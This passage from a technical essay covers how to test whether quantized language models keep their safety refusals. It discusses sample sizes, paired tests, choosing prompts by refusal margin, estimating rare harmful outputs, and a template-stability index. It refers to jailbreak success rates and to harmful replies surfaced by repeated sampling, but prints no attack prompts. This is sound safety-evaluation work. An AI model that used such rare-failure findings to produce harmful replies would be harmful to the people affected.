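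False alarms are as much of a problem. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a test of 30,000 prompts should produce about three failures. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of refusals would add about 300 false ones, and someone would have to read all the flagged responses to find the real failures.

The original model often fails on some prompts too, so the test has to detect an increase in the failure rate. Suppose the rate doubles from 2% to 4% because the compressed model stops refusing 2.5% of prompts and starts refusing another 0.5%. A paired test needs about 590 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase, while an unpaired test needs about 1,140 for each model.

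### Choosing prompts that reveal more

A prompt is informative if a damaged build and a sound one would probably respond to it differently. Kaur gives the example of an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed attempt then gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure, when the benchmark is used to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. If the attack succeeds 90% of the time against both models, a failed attempt gives no evidence. A jailbreak that already works almost every time on the original model is therefore of little use for finding damage from compression.

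**Sampling by type.** A random sample contains few examples of any rare type of request. If requests in one language make up 1% of the population, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them, and even if none of the 30 fail, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%. Taking 300 from each of ten types uses the same number of prompts and, if none fail, bounds each type's rate at about 1%. With ten bounds, the chance that at least one is wrong can be well above 5%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which addresses the same problem for several kinds of critical error, suggests dividing the 5% among them. Each type then gets 0.5%, and the bound for n prompts without a failure becomes 5.3/n, so excluding a 1% failure rate takes about 530 prompts per type.

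The evidence so far suggests that the test should include overt harmful requests, disguised ones, requests in other languages, replies that already begin to comply, and harmless requests that look alarming. The harmless requests would reveal whether a compressed model keeps its refusals by refusing too much.

A tester can use the original model's refusal margins to choose which prompts to check first, before running the compressed model. Computing these margins takes only the probabilities of the opening tokens, not full replies. In a held-out test of reward models by Shewale and colleagues, a randomly chosen flipped decision had a narrower original margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one 92.7% of the time. The noise formula did not improve on ranking by margin, so a tester can start with the narrowest margins without estimating σ.

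In the noise-floor study, testing only the least confident sixth of questions would have found the smaller model's flips at more than five times the average rate. But for the larger model's NVFP4 build, 21% of the flips lay outside the least confident 17.7% of questions, and refusals that break despite a wide margin may be more worrying. A tester with 10,000 prompts could therefore test the 1,000 with the narrowest margins and a random 1,000 of the rest. If none of the random 1,000 failed, the tester could bound the failure rate among the 9,000 wider-margin prompts at about 0.3%.

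A tester can average the error over only the 1% of inputs where it is largest. In the earlier example, two cases had the same overall mean of 1.099, but one had even errors and the other had a squared error of 100 on 0.1% of inputs. The mean over the worst 1% is 1.099 in the even case and 10.9 in the uneven one, so this measure distinguishes them.

The same calculation works for KL divergence or total variation at the first few tokens of each reply, averaged over the worst 1% of prompts. This average can be computed without a judge, but it measures how far the probabilities moved, not whether the model still refuses. It also can't reveal damage to a kind of prompt missing from the sample.

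### Outputs too rare to sample directly

Most refusal tests generate one reply per prompt, often by greedy decoding. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. With repeated sampling, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests, and Qwen to 63.9%.

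Some of these could be judging errors. A judge that wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000 would produce at least one false hit for 63% of requests. But only 17.9% of requests had a hit with another model, Olmo-3-7B, so this judge probably errs less often. Two builds could have the same greedy refusal rate and still differ in how often they fail under repeated attempts.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost of finding such failures with importance sampling. They draw replies from an altered version of the model that produces harmful ones more often, then weight each reply by

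w = (probability under the model of interest) / (probability under the altered version)

Suppose the first model gives a harmful reply 1 time in 10,000, the second gives one 1 time in 10, and each harmful reply has a weight of 0.001. A sample of 500 replies from the second model would contain about 50 harmful ones, so the estimated rate for the first model would be 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001. Sampling 500 replies directly from the first model would probably produce no harmful ones. The method matched estimates from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

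Wu and Hilton (2024) address a different question in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*: how often a random input makes a particular token the most likely one. They used models with one, two and four layers and chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to learn the true probabilities, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000.

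Importance sampling over inputs worked best. The main alternative, activation extrapolation, splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 65,000 activations yield about 4.3 billion combinations. It does not need to find an input that triggers the target token, but it assumes that the two parts are independent. A simpler method fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target token and the top token, and it barely beat guessing the same value for every token. That distribution is over inputs, not compression errors, but the result is a reason to distrust very small flip probabilities calculated from a normal curve.

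Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, give a probability of one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, their method was more accurate than recombination on two of the three small models and about equal on the third. If missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, recombination may be preferable because it tends to overestimate. Both studies estimated the probabilities of single tokens in very small models, which is far from estimating how often a chat model gives a harmful reply.

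Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a test. They measure each prompt's probability q of producing a harmful output and convert it to a score, −log(−log q). The highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the researchers fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

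For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a q of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a q of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if the line is straight, it will shrink by the same fraction with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast q is then about 0.2% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

Forecasts of misuse risk at 90,000 prompts, made from 900 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings tested, forecasts for the single riskiest prompt came that close 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, and it fits a line to only ten prompts. A tester could use the same prompts to make forecasts for a compressed model and its original, then compare them. Jones and colleagues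 did not test this use, and forecasts accurate only to within a factor of ten are too coarse to detect a doubling of the risk.

### The Refusal Template Stability Index

A cheaper idea is to look at how refusals begin. Kadadekar observed that builds which lost refusals also tended to lose their standard opening phrases. The Refusal Template Stability Index, or RTSI, combines the changes in four features of the replies:

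- the share that begin with the most common opening
- the number of different openings, relative to the number of replies
- the entropy of the openings, which measures how evenly the replies are spread among them
- the average length of refusals in tokens

The formula is

RTSI = Σ_i w_i φ_i

where φ_i is the size of the change in feature i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across all the builds in the study. The weight w_i is proportional to the strength of that feature's correlation with lost refusals. A score below 0.10 counts as low risk. If the four weights were equal, a build would reach that threshold when one feature changed by 40% of the range and the others did not change.

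RTSI flagged 22 of 45 compressed builds and rated the other 23 low risk. The flagged builds included all ten dangerous ones (the nine hidden-danger builds and one that narrowly missed the quality condition), so the other 12 were false alarms by this standard. Screening by the number of different openings alone also left 23 builds as low risk, but caught nine of the ten dangerous ones.

These results come from the data that Kadadekar used to set the weights and thresholds. Leaving out each build in turn and recomputing the weights gave the same outcome, but the features and thresholds stayed fixed. Even if the ten dangerous builds were a random sample, detecting all ten would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%.

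The keyword classifier that defined which builds were dangerous can mistake a reworded refusal for a lost one. RTSI also measures changes in wording, so part of its success may come from detecting the same rewording.

RTSI doesn't save much work either. To compute it, a tester must generate replies to harmful prompts from both the original model and the compressed build, and could then have a model judge label those replies directly. RTSI may help someone decide which of many builds to examine first, but Kadadekar warns that it needs recalibrating for other models and software, and that a low score doesn't guarantee a build is safe.

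### When a short test is enough

Many builds pass. In Kadadekar's audit, no llama.cpp build at about 4 to 8 bits changed the judged refusal rate by more than 2.8 points. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds shifted significantly after correction, and Ferrara's 27-billion-weight model kept refusing overt requests at every precision. For personal use of an 8-bit build of a large model, a paired test of a few hundred prompts, including disguised and harmless ones, is probably enough.

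Model size is not a reliable substitute for that test. Shewale and colleagues compressed Qwen3 reward models to the 4-bit format NF4 and found that the flip rate fell from 6.8% in the model with 0.6 billion weights to 1.2% in the one with 8 billion. But Hua and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models, and in the noise-floor study the larger model's NVFP4 build changed slightly more decisions than the smaller one's (1,502 versus 1,426).

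No low-compute proxy has reliably predicted which builds shift, either. Bits per weight, likelihood and the refusal direction all failed in Kaya's tests, and Kadadekar's internal measurements were no more reliable. Kaya therefore recommends comparing every 4-bit build with its original.

At 30 tokens per second, generating 128-token replies to 400 prompts from both the original and compressed models takes about an hour. The same test with 30,000 prompts takes about three days, plus the time to judge the replies. That would be too long for someone testing a model on a laptop for their own use, but reasonable for a compressed model that thousands of people will download. Many of those users can't run the original because it doesn't fit in memory, so whoever publishes the compressed model is better placed to test it. The developer could also publish the original model's replies for later testers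 to reuse.

The result applies only to the file tested. K-means can give a different weight error on each run, so a rebuilt product-quantized file needs its own test.
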